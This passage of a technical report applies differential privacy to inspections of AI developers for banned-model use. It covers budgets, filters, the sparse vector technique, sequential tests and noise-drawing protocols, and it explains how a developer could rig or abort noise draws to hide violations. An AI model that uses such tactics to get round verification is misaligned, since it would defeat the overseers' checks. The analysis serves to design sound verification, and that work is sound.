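Suppose five states inspect the same developer, and each receives answers with separately drawn noise and a total mu of 1. If the states pool their answers, the total rises to √5, or about 2.2. For ten states it would be about 3.2, which leaves almost no privacy. The developer will probably have to assume that allies pool their answers, since it can't check whether they do.

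If the developer divides a total mu of 1 among five states with separate noise, each state acting alone can reliably detect a one-quarter violation only if it is at least 66 units. If the states pool their answers, that threshold falls to 29 units. It is simpler to give every state the same noisy answer. Extra copies reveal nothing further, so the total mu stays at 1 and each state can detect a violation of 29 units. This works only if the states can agree on the questions.

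The developer also has to count disclosures outside the inspections, such as reports to a regulator or audits for a customer. *DPolicy* (2025), a paper on managing privacy risk within an organisation, uses composition to assess each new release together with the others. An exact figure in an annual report could cause far more privacy loss than the inspections, and the noise in the inspections wouldn't offset that loss.

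### Questions and noise levels chosen along the way

A verifier will want to choose each question after seeing the previous answer. All the composition rules above still hold in this case if the parties fix the number of questions and the privacy loss of each in advance. *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues* (2026) calls this partial adaptivity. An investigation often needs more freedom, because a suspicious count may call for one or more follow-up questions answered with less noise.

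Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016), in *Privacy Odometers and Filters*, examine what happens when the costs themselves depend on earlier answers. They give the example of an analyst who keeps asking questions until a noisy answer exceeds some threshold. Nobody can say in advance how many questions this will take, so no fixed ε covers the process. They propose two tools:

- A privacy filter starts with a fixed budget. After each answer, it decides whether the questioning may continue, and it stops the process before the loss exceeds the budget, except with a small probability.
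- A privacy odometer has no fixed budget. It reports a running upper limit on the loss so far, and with high probability all its readings are correct.

Adding up the epsilons works for both a filter and an odometer. The filter allows another question only if the sum stays within the budget. But Rogers and colleagues show that putting the chosen epsilons into the advanced composition formula doesn't give a valid version of either. The formula bounds the loss after a number of questions that the parties fixed beforehand. The running loss goes up and down by chance, and an analyst who can choose when to stop may stop at a peak.

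*Privacy Odometers and Filters: Pay-as-you-Go Composition* (2016) constructs a valid filter whose limit grows as it does under advanced composition, but with larger constants. It also proves that an odometer sometimes has to report a somewhat higher loss than a filter has to allow for, because the odometer's readings must hold at every possible stopping point. *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy* (2022) describes the 2016 filter's constants as too large for practical use and presents a filter that essentially matches advanced composition.

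Privacy loss is easy to track when the noise is Gaussian. According to *f-Differential Privacy Filters* (2026), the total loss can be limited accurately even when the loss from each answer depends on earlier answers. The filter adds up the squares of each answer's mu and stops when the next answer would take the sum above the square of the total budget. The same paper warns against treating other noise as approximately Gaussian, because this can underestimate the loss at realistic sampling rates.

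In the ten-year example, the total budget is 1 and each quarterly inspection uses 0.025 of it. Suppose the verifier finds a suspicious count in the third year and asks a follow-up question with μ = 0.5. The answer lets the verifier reliably detect a violation as small as 9.3 units, instead of 29. But it uses 0.25 of the budget, as much as ten ordinary inspections, so the filter will end the inspections two and a half years early.

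An odometer would let the verifier keep inspecting, and the developer would learn only afterwards how much privacy it had lost. *Accuracy-First Rényi Differential Privacy and Post-Processing Immunity* (2025) explains that an odometer's reading isn't a guarantee given in advance, partly because the reading can depend on the confidential data. A developer deciding whether to sign an agreement will therefore probably insist on a filter.

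A filter could also track the privacy loss from the actual answers, which is often well below the worst case. Taylor, Vippathalla and Coon (2026), in *An Information Hierarchy of Privacy Filters and Odometers*, distinguish three kinds of information that a filter can use: the plan fixed beforehand, the noise and questions used along the way, and the answers themselves. They prove that for some sequences of releases, each additional kind lets a filter allow arbitrarily more answers under the same guarantee. Their earlier paper, *Realisation-Level Privacy Filtering* (2026), constructs a filter that uses the answers themselves. In simulations, it allowed longer series of answers than filters based on Rényi accounting.

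Such filters are easy to get wrong. The stopping point depends on the same answers whose privacy loss the filter measures, and Taylor and colleagues report that natural-looking stopping rules can break the guarantee. They also designed the sequences with very large gains specifically to produce such gains. When an agreement fixes both the questions and the noise for all 40 inspections, the second kind of information adds nothing to the first. Adding up squares is probably good enough for a treaty, and both sides can check it by hand.

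### When the budget runs out

The strict response to an exhausted budget is to stop. In the example, the verifier would receive no more noisy counts after ten years, and a developer that knew the date could wait until then to cheat. It might also bring the date forward by provoking follow-up questions, for instance with unusual but legal workloads. (Rules that charge the budget only for alarms can make it last longer.)

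Planning for a longer period from the start avoids a sudden end but makes every inspection less able to detect violations. Over 30 years, or 120 inspections, with a total mu of 1, the smallest violation lasting one quarter that the verifier can reliably detect is 51 units instead of 29. With Laplace noise, basic composition and a total ε of 1, it would be 939 units.

Alternatively, the noise can grow over time. If each decade uses half the privacy budget of the one before, measured in mu squared, inspections can continue forever with a total mu below 1.42. The smallest reliably detectable one-quarter violation is 29 units in the first decade, 42 in the second, 59 in the third and 83 in the fourth. This approach is attractive only if later violations are less dangerous or the verifier expects to have better sources by then.

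Renewing the budget keeps the inspections as sensitive as before, but the old losses remain because the verifier still has the old answers, and nobody can confirm that it has deleted every copy. *Continual Counting with Gradual Privacy Expiration* (2024) calls refreshing a budget very problematic, because in the worst case, for example when the same data is used again, it multiplies the privacy loss by the number of refreshes. With Gaussian noise, the loss grows somewhat more slowly. If each decade has a mu of 1, the total after three decades is √3, or about 1.7, for a secret that lasted throughout. At δ = 10^-5, ε rises from 4.4 after one decade to 8.4 after three.

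### Apple's daily allowance

Apple renewed its privacy budget every day in an early commercial use of differential privacy. From 2016, phones and computers whose owners had opted in sent Apple information such as which emoji the owners used. Each device added noise to its own data before sending it, so Apple didn't receive the exact values.

Apple didn't say how much privacy loss the system allowed, so Tang, Korolova and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*, examined the code. Each item had an ε of 1 or 2, which is a common range in research. But a device could send several items a day, and for the four uses that Apple had announced, the daily limits added up to 16. New words accounted for 4 of this, links into apps for 10, and emoji and search hints for 1 each. (The links feature wasn't yet active on the Mac version they tested,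 which lowered the actual maximum there to 6.)

The software topped up the privacy-loss allowance every day, and unused amounts carried over. Someone who used no emoji for 20 days could therefore incur 20 days' worth of privacy loss in the next two. The software set no lifetime limit. By basic composition, the permitted total after a year was 5,840, which is too large for the definition to guarantee any meaningful privacy.

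Tang and colleagues praised Apple for using differential privacy and for safeguards such as a fixed ceiling on the ε of each item. They objected that users couldn't learn their total privacy loss and that Apple could change it without telling anyone. A test version of the next iPhone software had already raised the total ε allowed per day by at least 29. They asked Apple to publish its method, let users adjust the rate of privacy loss, and set meaningful limits for each day and for the lifetime of a device.

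Apple has since disclosed more. *Learning with Privacy at Scale*, from December 2017, describes a privacy parameter for each event and a limit on the number of records. Apple's *Differential Privacy Overview* lists an ε of 2 or 4 for each contribution and allows one or two contributions a day for each listed feature. Those daily limits add up to at least 30, although they cover more features than the 2017 study did. The overview gives no lifetime total. In it, Apple acknowledges that many observations of one user could in theory reveal something about that user's activity, and describes the protection as applying to activity in a given period.

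The technique remains in use. In 2025, Apple described using it for Apple Intelligence, its AI features, with data from people who share device analytics. The Apple news site MacStories quotes Apple's explanation that it polls devices at random and that some of the replies are random too. Apple can discover a term only if hundreds of people use it. As of September 2026, Apple's privacy information still described the opt-in collection of aggregated trends.

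Apple's main defence against accumulated privacy loss is to leave identifiers out of the reports, which makes it harder to gather one user's answers and average them. Tang and colleagues left open how much protection this adds. An AI inspection can't use that defence, because the verifier always knows which developer it is inspecting. Renewing the privacy budget daily or yearly would therefore be riskier there than it was for Apple's users. The privacy accounting could at least be more open, since both parties have to agree on the noise and can keep a shared record of every answer and the privacy loss it added.

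### Letting old secrets expire

Some secrets lose their value over time, such as a training method that gave the developer an advantage in the first year but may be common knowledge by the eighth. Once it is, the old answers about it no longer matter. Under privacy with expiration, the guarantee for a piece of data weakens as the data ages. *Continual Counting with Gradual Privacy Expiration* studies this for a running count and finds that the faster the protection expires, the smaller the error in the count can be.

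An inspection agreement could limit privacy loss over a rolling window, for example by capping the total mu at 1 over any five years. Each of the 20 quarterly inspections in the window then has a mu of 0.22, and the verifier can reliably detect a violation of 21 units that lasts one quarter. Inspections can continue indefinitely on these terms. The total privacy loss for a workload or method that lasts less than five years never exceeds the agreed limit.

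Secrets that the developer uses for longer lose more privacy. The total mu is 1.4 for a method used for ten years and 2 for one used for twenty. The verifier's answers from the first year still reveal information about such a method, even if the agreement no longer counts them. Expiry therefore works only if it depends on when the developer stopped using the secret. A developer that expects to keep a core design for decades should ask for a budget that covers decades, and the verifier will then have to accept more noise in every inspection.

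## Ways to spend less of the budget on routine inspections

Most inspections of a compliant developer find nothing, yet a noisy count uses as much of the privacy budget in an uneventful quarter as in one with a violation. A verifier that doesn't need a separate count every quarter can use much less noise. The reduction depends on the kind of violation it is looking for and how long the developer's secrets stay sensitive.

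### Paying only for the alarm

The sparse vector technique replaces the noisy count with a pass or an alarm. Wang, in *Lecture 3 Sparse vector technique and linear query release*, suggests using it to find anomalies in a time series, where most values are small and nobody needs to know them exactly. A quarterly failure count fits that description. In the textbook version, the parties agree on a threshold, and the sealed environment then does the following:

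1. Before the first inspection, it draws one Laplace noise value of scale 2/ε, adds it to the threshold and keeps the result secret.
2. At each inspection, it adds fresh Laplace noise of scale 4/ε to the failure count.
3. If the noisy count is below the noisy threshold, it outputs a pass and keeps the same noisy threshold for next time.
4. Otherwise, it outputs an alarm and stops.

The series has a total privacy loss of ε, however many inspections it contains. *Proving Differential Privacy via Probabilistic Couplings* (2016) points out that the ordinary composition rule would count a privacy loss for every comparison, so the lower total of ε needs its own proof.

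*Understanding the Sparse Vector Technique for Differential Privacy* (Lyu, Su and Li, 2016) gives that proof in two steps, the first of which covers the passes. If two states of the evidence differ only in the defence ministry's workload, which runs for all ten years, each quarterly count differs by at most 1. If all 40 inspections pass in the first state with a noisy threshold of 30, all 40 would also pass in the second with a noisy threshold of 31 and the same noise on the counts, because no count is more than 1 higher. A single move of the threshold by 1 therefore accounts for all the passes together. With noise of scale 2/ε on the threshold, that move changes the probability that all the inspections pass by a factor of at most e^(ε/2), whether there are 40 passes or 4,000.

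The alarm uses the other half of the budget. The threshold is now 1 higher in the second state and the count may be 1 lower, so the noise on that count may have to be 2 higher to trigger the same alarm. At scale 4/ε, this again changes the probability by a factor of at most e^(ε/2). A second alarm would need another such adjustment, so the environment stops after the first.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unleash the Power of Ellipsis*, quote the textbook limit on the error. With probability 1 − β, every one of n comparisons is correct except when the true count lies within this distance of the threshold:

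8 × (ln n + ln(2/β)) / ε

For 40 inspections, ε = 1 and β = 1%, the distance is about 72 units. If compliant behavior always gives a count of zero, the parties could set the threshold at 72 and catch violations of about 144 units or more with 99% probability.

This bound is guaranteed but not tight. *Deciding Accuracy of Differential Privacy Schemes* (2020) rearranges the formula to give the chance of an error for any chosen distance. For distances below 35 units, the result exceeds 100%, so the formula gives no useful bound. But a direct calculation from the two Laplace distributions shows that a threshold of 31.5 keeps the chance of any false alarm in ten years at 1%. At that threshold, a violation of 48 units that lasts one quarter triggers an alarm with 99% probability.

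With the same total ε of 1 and the same false alarm rate over the decade, noisy counts would catch a violation only if it reached 460 units with Laplace noise, or 138 units with Gaussian noise and δ = 10^-5. With a total mu of 1 (ε = 4.38), Gaussian counts catch a violation of 37 units, and the sparse vector technique catches one of 11 units.

The smallest violation the verifier can detect grows only with the logarithm of the number of inspections. Extending the agreement from 10 years to 30 raises it from 48 units to 53, whereas with Laplace counts it rises from 460 to about 1,500. The verifier can also choose a new question each quarter after seeing the earlier results, as long as one workload can change each answer by at most 1.

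Liu and colleagues reduce the noise further. Earlier proofs treated each comparison as if it revealed the noisy count, but the verifier learns only which side of the threshold the count fell on. Because this reveals less, they can add exponential noise to the counts, which is always positive and varies less than Laplace noise of the same scale. In their experiments, the full method, which also corrects the threshold and repeats some comparisons, improved various accuracy measures by 2% to 50%. In the ten-year example, exponential noise alone lowers the detectable violation from 48 units to about 40.

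The sparse vector technique is worth using only when the same secret can affect many inspections. If no workload lasts longer than a quarter, ordinary counts need only Laplace noise of scale 1. A verifier can use those counts to detect a violation of 11.5 units with the same error rates, so replacing them with passes and alarms would make detection worse.

Reusing one noisy threshold can also make inspections less sensitive for the whole decade. In one agreement out of a hundred, the noise raises the threshold by more than 7.8 units. The technique also makes poor use of evidence that builds up over time, because it compares each quarter with the threshold separately. A violation that lasts all ten years has to produce about 29 failures per quarter to be 99% likely to trigger an alarm at some point. A single noisy total at the end of the decade, also at ε = 1, would reveal a violation that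 produces 7.8 failures per quarter.

### Versions that give no privacy

Small changes to the procedure can break its privacy guarantee. Lyu and colleagues compared six versions, five of them from earlier publications, and found that only two provided the intended privacy.

Two of the faulty versions have no limit on the number of alarms, and one of them also adds no noise to the counts. Neither satisfies differential privacy for any finite ε. An inspection agreement could easily omit the limit too, since a verifier will want the quarterly checks to continue after an alarm. Chen and Machanavajjhala (2015) had already warned against such versions in *On the Privacy Properties of Variants on the Sparse Vector Technique*, although Lyu and colleagues also found an error in their proof.

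Another version does limit the number of alarms to c, but doesn't increase the noise to match. Its true privacy loss is (1 + 6c)/4 times the stated one. In the application it was written for, c was at least 50, so a stated ε of 1 meant an actual ε of at least 75. The corrected version by Lyu and colleagues multiplies the noise on the counts by c and leaves the threshold noise unchanged. To allow five alarms at a total ε of 1, the environment would need count noise of scale 20, instead of the 4 needed for one alarm.

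The remaining faulty version, from a set of lecture notes, publishes the noisy count that crossed the threshold when an alarm occurs. This tells the verifier that the noisy threshold was no higher than that count, so the threshold can no longer be shifted freely in the proof to account for the passes. *LightDP* (2016) describes how to fix this by drawing new noise for the published count, which uses additional privacy budget.

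The verifier may be able to learn something about the size of a violation without using this extra budget. Ding, Wang and colleagues show in *Free Gap Information from the Differentially Private Sparse Vector and Noisy Max* that the technique can also release the gap between the noisy count and the noisy threshold at no further privacy loss. The gap doesn't reveal where the threshold was.

Both sides can test the software before they sign. *Testing Differential Privacy with Dual Interpreters* (2020) presents DPCheck, a tool that rejected all four faulty versions and accepted the two correct ones.

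### Running totals

Some violations matter because of their total over several years, so the verifier wants a running total of failures. A record from the first quarter contributes to every later total, and each new total reveals a little more about that record. Dwork, Naor and colleagues studied this problem in 2010 under the name "continual observation". *Randomize the Future* (2021) gives the example of a search engine that tracks popular web addresses.

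Suppose each workload lasts one quarter and the developer allows a total mu of 1. The simplest solution is to add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each quarter's count and sum the noisy counts. No record appears in more than one count, so this uses the budget only once. But the errors add up, and the standard deviation of the total grows with the square root of the number of quarters, to 2.8 after 8 quarters and 6.3 after 40.

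The binary tree mechanism adds up fewer noisy numbers. For eight quarters, the environment computes 15 sums over blocks of different lengths and adds noise to each sum once.

| Length of block | Quarters covered by each block |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1; 2; 3; 4; 5; 6; 7; 8 |
| 2 | 1–2; 3–4; 5–6; 7–8 |
| 4 | 1–4; 5–8 |
| 8 | 1–8 |

A record from quarter 3 appears in four blocks, one of each length, which cover quarters 3, 3–4, 1–4 and 1–8. If the noise on every block has a standard deviation of 2, each block has a mu of 0.5 for that record. The squares of the four mu values add up to 1, so the total mu is 1.

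The verifier gets the total after seven quarters by adding the blocks for quarters 1–4, 5–6 and 7. This total contains three noise values, which give it a standard deviation of 3.5. After eight quarters, one block covers the whole period and the standard deviation is 2. No total in this tree needs more than three blocks.

With eight quarters, the tree is slightly worse than simple addition in most quarters, but it scales better. Doubling the number of quarters to 16 adds one row to the table, so each record appears in one more block and the worst total needs one more block. The error therefore grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of quarters instead of its square root.

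Newer methods reduce the error by reusing noise. One of them draws a fresh Gaussian value each quarter and adds a weighted sum of all the values drawn so far to the running total. The newest value has weight 1, the one before it 1/2, then 3/8, 5/16 and so on. Sharing only part of the noise between totals avoids two problems. The verifier could subtract one total from the next to get an exact count if the noise were identical, or combine many totals to average it out if the noise were independent each time. The next table gives the largest standard deviation of the error in any running total, for a total mu of 1.

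| Updates over the agreement | Adding noisy counts | Binary tree | Correlated noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (quarterly for 2 years) | 2.8 | 3.5 | 1.7 |
| 40 (quarterly for 10 years) | 6.3 | 5.5 | 2.2 |
| 520 (weekly for 10 years) | 23 | 9.5 | 3.1 |
| 3,650 (daily for 10 years) | 60 | 11.5 | 3.7 |

With 40 quarterly updates and compliant records that never fail, the verifier can detect a total of 13 failures with 99% probability while keeping the chance of any false alarm over the decade at 1%. The failures can occur in one quarter or be spread over all ten years. If the verifier summed independent noisy counts instead, it would need about 37 failures.

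In return, the figures for individual quarters become less accurate. Subtracting one total from the next gives a single quarter's count with a standard deviation of about 1.7 instead of 1.

Running totals also do little to protect lasting secrets. The ministry's ten-year workload can change the final total by 40, and hiding that difference at a mu of 1 takes noise with a standard deviation of at least 40. The verifier then needs 186 failures over the decade, the same number as with ordinary noisy counts. Rearranging the noise can't reduce this number, because the secret and the violation change the same total.

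### Tests that stop when the evidence is strong enough

The third way to use less of the budget is to check fewer records. A sequential test updates the evidence after each record and stops as soon as there is enough for a decision. The classic example is the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed during the Second World War. It multiplies the likelihood ratios of the records checked so far and stops with an alarm if the product exceeds an upper boundary, or with a finding of compliance if the product falls below a lower one.

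The point at which a test stops can reveal private information. *DP-SPRT* (Michel, Basu and Kaufmann, 2025) gives the example of a clinical trial that stops because a side effect is too common. Anyone who knows the stopping rule can deduce that the last participant had the side effect. Similarly, an inspection that stops with an alarm reveals that the last record failed its check.

DP-SPRT makes a sequential test private by extending the sparse vector technique to two boundaries. Its input is the number of failures after each record. The environment draws one Laplace value of scale 2/ε, which moves both boundaries outward or both inward, and then adds fresh noise of scale 4/ε to the count at every step. The output is a series of instructions to continue, followed by a verdict of compliance or violation. The whole output uses ε of the privacy budget for any one record, whereas running a separate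 sparse vector test for each boundary would use 2ε.

The boundaries also have to be further apart than in Wald's test, because the noise can cause an error at every step. Michel and colleagues calculate the extra distance in advance. In simulations with failure rates of 30% and 70%, the actual error rates were well below the 5% target, so the extra distance is probably larger than necessary. DP-SPRT needed no more records than an earlier private test called PrivSPRT, and often fewer. PrivSPRT, which sets its boundaries by simulation, sometimes exceeded the target error rate.

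### Why private e-values need biased noise

With e-values, the verifier can order an extra inspection because the last result looked suspicious, multiply the e-values from all the inspections, and still keep the false alarm rate at or below 1% by raising an alarm only when the product reaches 100. An ordinary test loses its error guarantee if the verifier adds data in this way.

The limit on false alarms depends on the e-value averaging at most one for a compliant developer, and ordinary noise breaks that condition. Suppose the true e-value is 1 and the noise shifts its logarithm up or down by 1 with equal probability. The noise averages zero, but the released e-value is either 2.72 or 0.37, which average 1.54. After ten such inspections, the product of the released e-values averages about 77. A rule that would limit false alarms to 1% if the average were one then guarantees only that they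 are at most 77%.

*Differentially Private E-Values* (Csillag and Mesquita, 2025) restores the condition by shifting the noise downwards. In the illustration, dividing each released e-value by 1.54 brings the average back to one. Gaussian noise on the logarithm must be shifted down by half its variance. The size of the noise depends on how much one record can change the logarithm of the e-value.

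If compliant records never fail and each failure multiplies the e-value by e, a mu of 1 gives noise with a standard deviation of 1 and a shift of 0.5. Each quarter, the environment computes the e-value from that quarter's records, adds the shifted noise to the e-value's logarithm and releases the result. It can do this indefinitely if no workload appears in more than one quarter.

If a violator averages one failure per quarter, each quarter then adds an average of 1 to the log evidence, and the shift subtracts 0.5. The evidence reaches 100 to 1, or 4.6 on the log scale, after about nine quarters on average. But if only 0.1% of the 300 records fail, each quarter adds 0.3 and the shift still subtracts 0.5, so the evidence tends to shrink even though the developer is cheating. Releasing one e-value a year solves this because the shift then subtracts 0.5 once a year instead of every quarter.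 Four quarters add 1.2, and the evidence reaches 4.6 in about seven years.

Csillag and Mesquita tested their method on a task similar to AI oversight, in which a monitor must raise an alarm if a deployed model's average error exceeds a safety limit. When they simulated a sudden deterioration, the private monitor with Gaussian noise often detected it almost as quickly as an exact monitor, even at strong privacy settings. The Laplace version was available only at weaker privacy settings.

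### How soon a private test can stop

Releasing results more often requires more noise, but waiting delays the alarm. Jacobsen and colleagues balance the two with a private e-process, a series of e-values that remains valid whenever the verifier decides to stop. The environment publishes updates at gradually longer intervals and repeats its last output in between, which uses no more of the privacy budget. Each update uses only the records since the previous one, and adds Laplace noise and a downward shift.

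A setting called the competitive ratio determines the update schedule. At a ratio of 3, the average log evidence is at least a third of the theoretical maximum at every stopping time after the first update. If ε = 1, 1% of records contain a violation, and compliant records never fail, the formula gives the first four updates at about 350, 540, 720 and 920 records. A lower ratio guarantees more evidence but delays the first update.

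Jacobsen and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the average number of records that any private sequential test needs, whether or not it uses e-values. Michel and colleagues prove a similar but slightly weaker limit. The table applies the stronger limit to the earlier example, in which 0.1% of a compliant developer's records fail and 1% of a violator's do, with 1% false alarms and 95% detection. The fixed samples are the sizes a simple threshold test needs. The other rows are lower limits on the average, so an actual test may need more records.

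| Test | Exact | ε = 1 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sample | 770 | 1,170 | 7,300 |
| Sequential, developer in violation | 300 | 500 | 4,700 |
| Sequential, compliant developer | 430 | 550 | 3,400 |

Stopping early could therefore save up to about half of the checks at ε = 1, and somewhat less at ε = 0.1 if the developer is in violation. It is unclear how much of this saving an inspection would achieve. Michel and colleagues show that DP-SPRT comes within a constant factor of their limit when the two failure rates are close and the error rates are small, but the constant in their proof is 48. A tenfold difference in failure rates is also far from the case they analyse.

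Jacobsen and colleagues compared e-processes with DP-SPRT by testing a failure rate of 30% against several alternatives, with both error rates limited to 2.5%. Because DP-SPRT can decide in either direction, they ran two e-processes side by side, each with half the privacy budget. Over 100 trials per setting, the pair consistently stopped earlier than DP-SPRT, even though DP-SPRT was designed for this kind of data. Jacobsen and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions from one experiment, and neither they nor the DP-SPRT team tested failure rates as low as an inspector would expect.

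### Choosing a method for each kind of violation

If the noise has to protect a workload or method that lasts for years, the sparse vector technique can detect far smaller sudden violations than a series of noisy counts. Ordinary noisy counts are better at detecting sudden violations if everything the developer wants to hide lasts only a quarter.

A running total with correlated noise is the right way to track a slow accumulation, especially with weekly or daily updates. It lets the verifier see roughly how close the developer is to a cumulative limit, which a series of passes wouldn't show. But the parties must be able to limit how many periods one workload can affect.

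A sequential test is well suited to detecting violations that persist at a low, roughly constant rate. A developer could instead comply until DP-SPRT ends with a finding of compliance, and then start cheating. An e-process for detecting violations never ends with such a finding, so testing can continue, but clean records may lower the accumulated evidence of violations. After five compliant years, evidence from a new violation would first have to make up that deficit. The parties could start a new test every year and divide the permitted false alarm rate among the tests, but each test would then need a higher alarm threshold.

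An agreement could combine these methods, but their privacy losses would add up under the usual composition rules. None of the methods can avoid the detection limit for a single protected unit, which applies to everything the verifier sees over the whole period. Suppose one workload uses a banned model for ten years and is protected with a total ε of 1. If the verifier allows a 1% chance of a false alarm over the decade, it has at most a 2.7% chance of ever detecting the violation. The textbook sparse vector technique achieves about 1.3%.

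## Who draws the noise and how the other side can trust it

The detection rates calculated so far hold only if the noise is random and the verifier doesn't know it. In the earlier example, 15 of 300 sampled records used a banned model, and randomly drawn Laplace noise at ε = 1 almost never kept the reported count below the alarm threshold of 3.9. A developer that chooses the noise itself can pick −12, report a count of 3 and pass every time. A verifier that chooses or learns the noise can subtract it and recover the exact count.

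Noise also gives a dishonest data holder an excuse. *Verifiable Differential Privacy* (Biswas and Cormode, 2022) describes a data holder that distorts a statistic, blames the difference on the noise and refuses to reveal the noise because that would undo the privacy protection. Excessive noise can also shield a company from scrutiny. Meta agreed in a discrimination settlement to report statistics to outside auditors. Bell, Goldwasser and colleagues ask how Meta can protect its users' privacy and still convince the auditors that the figures are true (*Certifying Private Probabilistic Mechanisms*, 2024).

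Statistical tests do little to show whether the developer drew the noise honestly. *Harnessing Sparsification in Federated Learning* (2025) considers servers that add noise to long lists of numbers, and compares one server's draws with another's to see whether they follow the same distribution. Adding noise to a failure count takes only one draw, and almost any single value could have come from honest noise. Capping the noise would limit how large a violation the developer could hide, but it wouldn't show that the draw was honest.

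Adding up noise from several sources works when there are many of them. In *Distributed HDMM* (2025), each participant adds a little noise, and the total must be large enough to protect everyone even after a dishonest server subtracts the shares it knows. Two rivals can't use this method because, once the verifier subtracts its own share, only the developer's is left, and the developer could have chosen it to hide a violation.

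### One seed from two sources

The two sides can combine random bits instead of noise values. Each side makes a string of bits, and the two strings are combined with XOR, which gives 0 where the bits are equal and 1 where they differ, so 0110 and 1010 give 1100. If one side makes its string from fair coin tosses, independently of the other side's string, the result is as random as those tosses, so each side has to trust only its own coins.

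A side that saw the other's string first could choose its own to get any result it liked. Commitments prevent this. A commitment works like a sealed envelope, since nobody else can read the string inside and its owner can't change it. Once the parties have agreed on the question, ε and a formula that turns random bits into noise, an inspection could run as follows:

1. Each side draws 256 random bits and commits to them.
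2. The developer loads the sampled records into the sealed environment, and the clusters check them against the hashes. The evidence can no longer change.
3. Each side gives its string to the environment, which checks it against the commitment and combines the two strings into a seed.
4. Each cluster computes the noise from the seed and adds it to its own count of failures.
5. The environment releases the noisy count if all the clusters agree on it.

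The clusters need a common seed because Cankaya's design releases a result only when all three clusters produce the same one. If each cluster drew its own whole-number noise at ε = 1, the results would match in about 11% of attempts, but in nine out of ten of those matches all three draws would be zero and the environment would release the exact count.

A shared seed also makes a rigged noise generator easier to catch. *GPM* (2025) presents a noise mechanism designed to plant undetectable backdoors in differentially private systems. If three independently built clusters must compute the same number from the same seed, a single rigged cluster can only block the release. Both sides still have to check the formula.

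The verifier must never learn the seed. The developer can usually work out the noise after the release by rerunning the checks on its own records and subtracting the true count from the released one. That is too late to be useful for a single count, but not when later answers reuse old noise, as the running totals with correlated noise do. After 39 quarterly totals, the developer could predict about 55% of the variance of the noise in the fortieth. It could wait to cheat until the noise carried over from earlier quarters was strongly negative. The detection rates given for running totals don't account for such timing.

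The developer might also learn the seed too early, because in Cankaya's design it can monitor the link that carries the verifier's messages into the environment, to make sure nothing travels back. The verifier's string should therefore arrive last, when the developer can no longer change its records or its own string. Alternatively, inspectors could carry the string in on a storage device.

### Aborting after an unwelcome draw

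Each result reaches the verifier through equipment that the developer controls and that strips out any hidden signals. The developer can therefore see a bad result before the verifier does, cut the connection and blame a fault. If six sampled records violate the rules, a noisy count at ε = 1 has a 6% chance of staying below the alarm threshold of 3.9. If every fault leads to a fresh draw, the chance that at least one of ten draws stays below the threshold is 47%.

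*Robust, Lightweight Locally Differentially Private Histogram Estimation* (Sun, Imola and He, 2026) studies this problem in surveys where thousands of people add noise to their own answers. A participant who can see the noisy answer and still change the random bits can keep redrawing them until they produce the answer the participant wants, with a valid proof for each attempt. The protocol prevents this by making participants commit to their answer and random bits before the server sends its own random bits. A participant can still withhold the single noisy answer that results, which Sun, Imola and He call selective dropout.

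An earlier protocol prevents selective dropout by encrypting the answer so that the participant can't read it. For a simple yes-or-no question, this takes the participant and the server more than 20 minutes each. Sun and colleagues allow dropout instead, and their protocol takes less than half a second per participant. They show that for several survey methods, dropout does much less damage than freely chosen answers. That result doesn't help an inspector much, because the developer gives only one answer, and withholding it leaves the inspector with no result.

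An inspection agreement can require every rerun to use the same two strings. The noise is then the same each time, so a developer who aborts gains only a delay. If no result arrives by an agreed deadline, the verifier treats the inspection as an alarm.

A theorem by Bell and colleagues supports the second rule. In their protocol, a cheating data holder can make particular results less likely but, apart from a negligible error, never more likely, and all the lost probability turns into visible failures. If every failure counts as an alarm, cheating can't reduce the chance of an alarm. The deadline has to leave time for repairs, though, because any honest breakdown that outlasts it would cause a false alarm.

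The verifier can abuse faults too. It could program its cluster to return a wrong result whenever the defence ministry's record fails its check. The clusters would then disagree, the environment would release nothing, and the verifier could infer from the missing output what the noise was meant to hide. Cankaya notes that each deliberate fault can leak one bit and proposes an agreed limit on the number of faults. The draft leaves open how much leakage from faults and retries is acceptable. Differential privacy accounting can't be used to settle this, because a fault of this kind has no finite ε.

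### Asking the same question again

The environment should store each answer, or the strings that produced it, and return the same answer whenever a question is repeated, so that the verifier cannot average the noise away.

Using the same noise for different evidence would be a serious mistake. In the earlier subtraction example, if the counts with and without the ministry's record had the same noise, subtracting one from the other would cancel the noise and leave a difference of exactly 1. The formula for the noise should therefore take the question and the list of hashes as inputs, along with the seed.

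The verifier could also reword a question to get a second noisy measurement of the same fact. For example, it could ask how many records passed and then how many failed, since the two numbers add up to 300. The environment could detect simple cases like this, but no program will detect every equivalent question, so counting every new wording against the privacy budget is safer.

If the noise were computed from the hashes alone, without random bits from the verifier, the developer could try trivial changes to its records in advance, such as an extra space in a log file, until the noise was favorable. With six violating records and a 6% chance of success per attempt, it would need about 16 attempts on average. Bell and colleagues prove that a similar attack defeats the Fiat–Shamir method, a standard way to remove interaction from proofs by replacing the verifier's random messages with hashes.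 The method is safe for many proofs of fixed facts, but not when the output itself has to be random.

One proposal is to replace the verifier's coin tosses with the public random numbers published by NIST, provided the data holder has committed first. A rival of the United States might not trust an American source, so the parties could use XOR to combine sources from several countries. Only one of the sources would then have to be trustworthy.

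### Rounding errors that reveal the answer

A correct formula for the noise can still fail to protect privacy when a computer runs it, because computers usually store fractions as floating-point numbers, which have limited precision. Mironov (2012), in *On Significance of the Least Significant Bits For Differential Privacy*, found that the textbook method for drawing Laplace noise leaves gaps between the values it can produce, and that the positions of the gaps depend on the true answer. A released value of 3.7182…, with all its digits, might be possible if the true count is 3 and impossible if it is 2. The verifier could then rule out 2 with certainty, whatever ε the parties had agreed on.

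The attack needed only a few queries, and all four general-purpose systems then publicly available were vulnerable. Jin, McMurtry and colleagues (2021), in *Are We There Yet?*, extended it to Gaussian noise, including the noise used to train models. They also found a flaw in the timing of noise generation. An inspection can avoid this flaw by releasing every result at a fixed time.

The usual remedy for the gaps is discrete noise, which takes only whole-number values. The discrete version of Laplace noise gives z a probability proportional to e^(−ε|z|). At ε = 1, the noise is 0 with probability 46%, +1 or −1 with 17% each, and +2 or −2 with 6% each. Any true count can produce any whole number as output, so the least significant digits reveal nothing extra.

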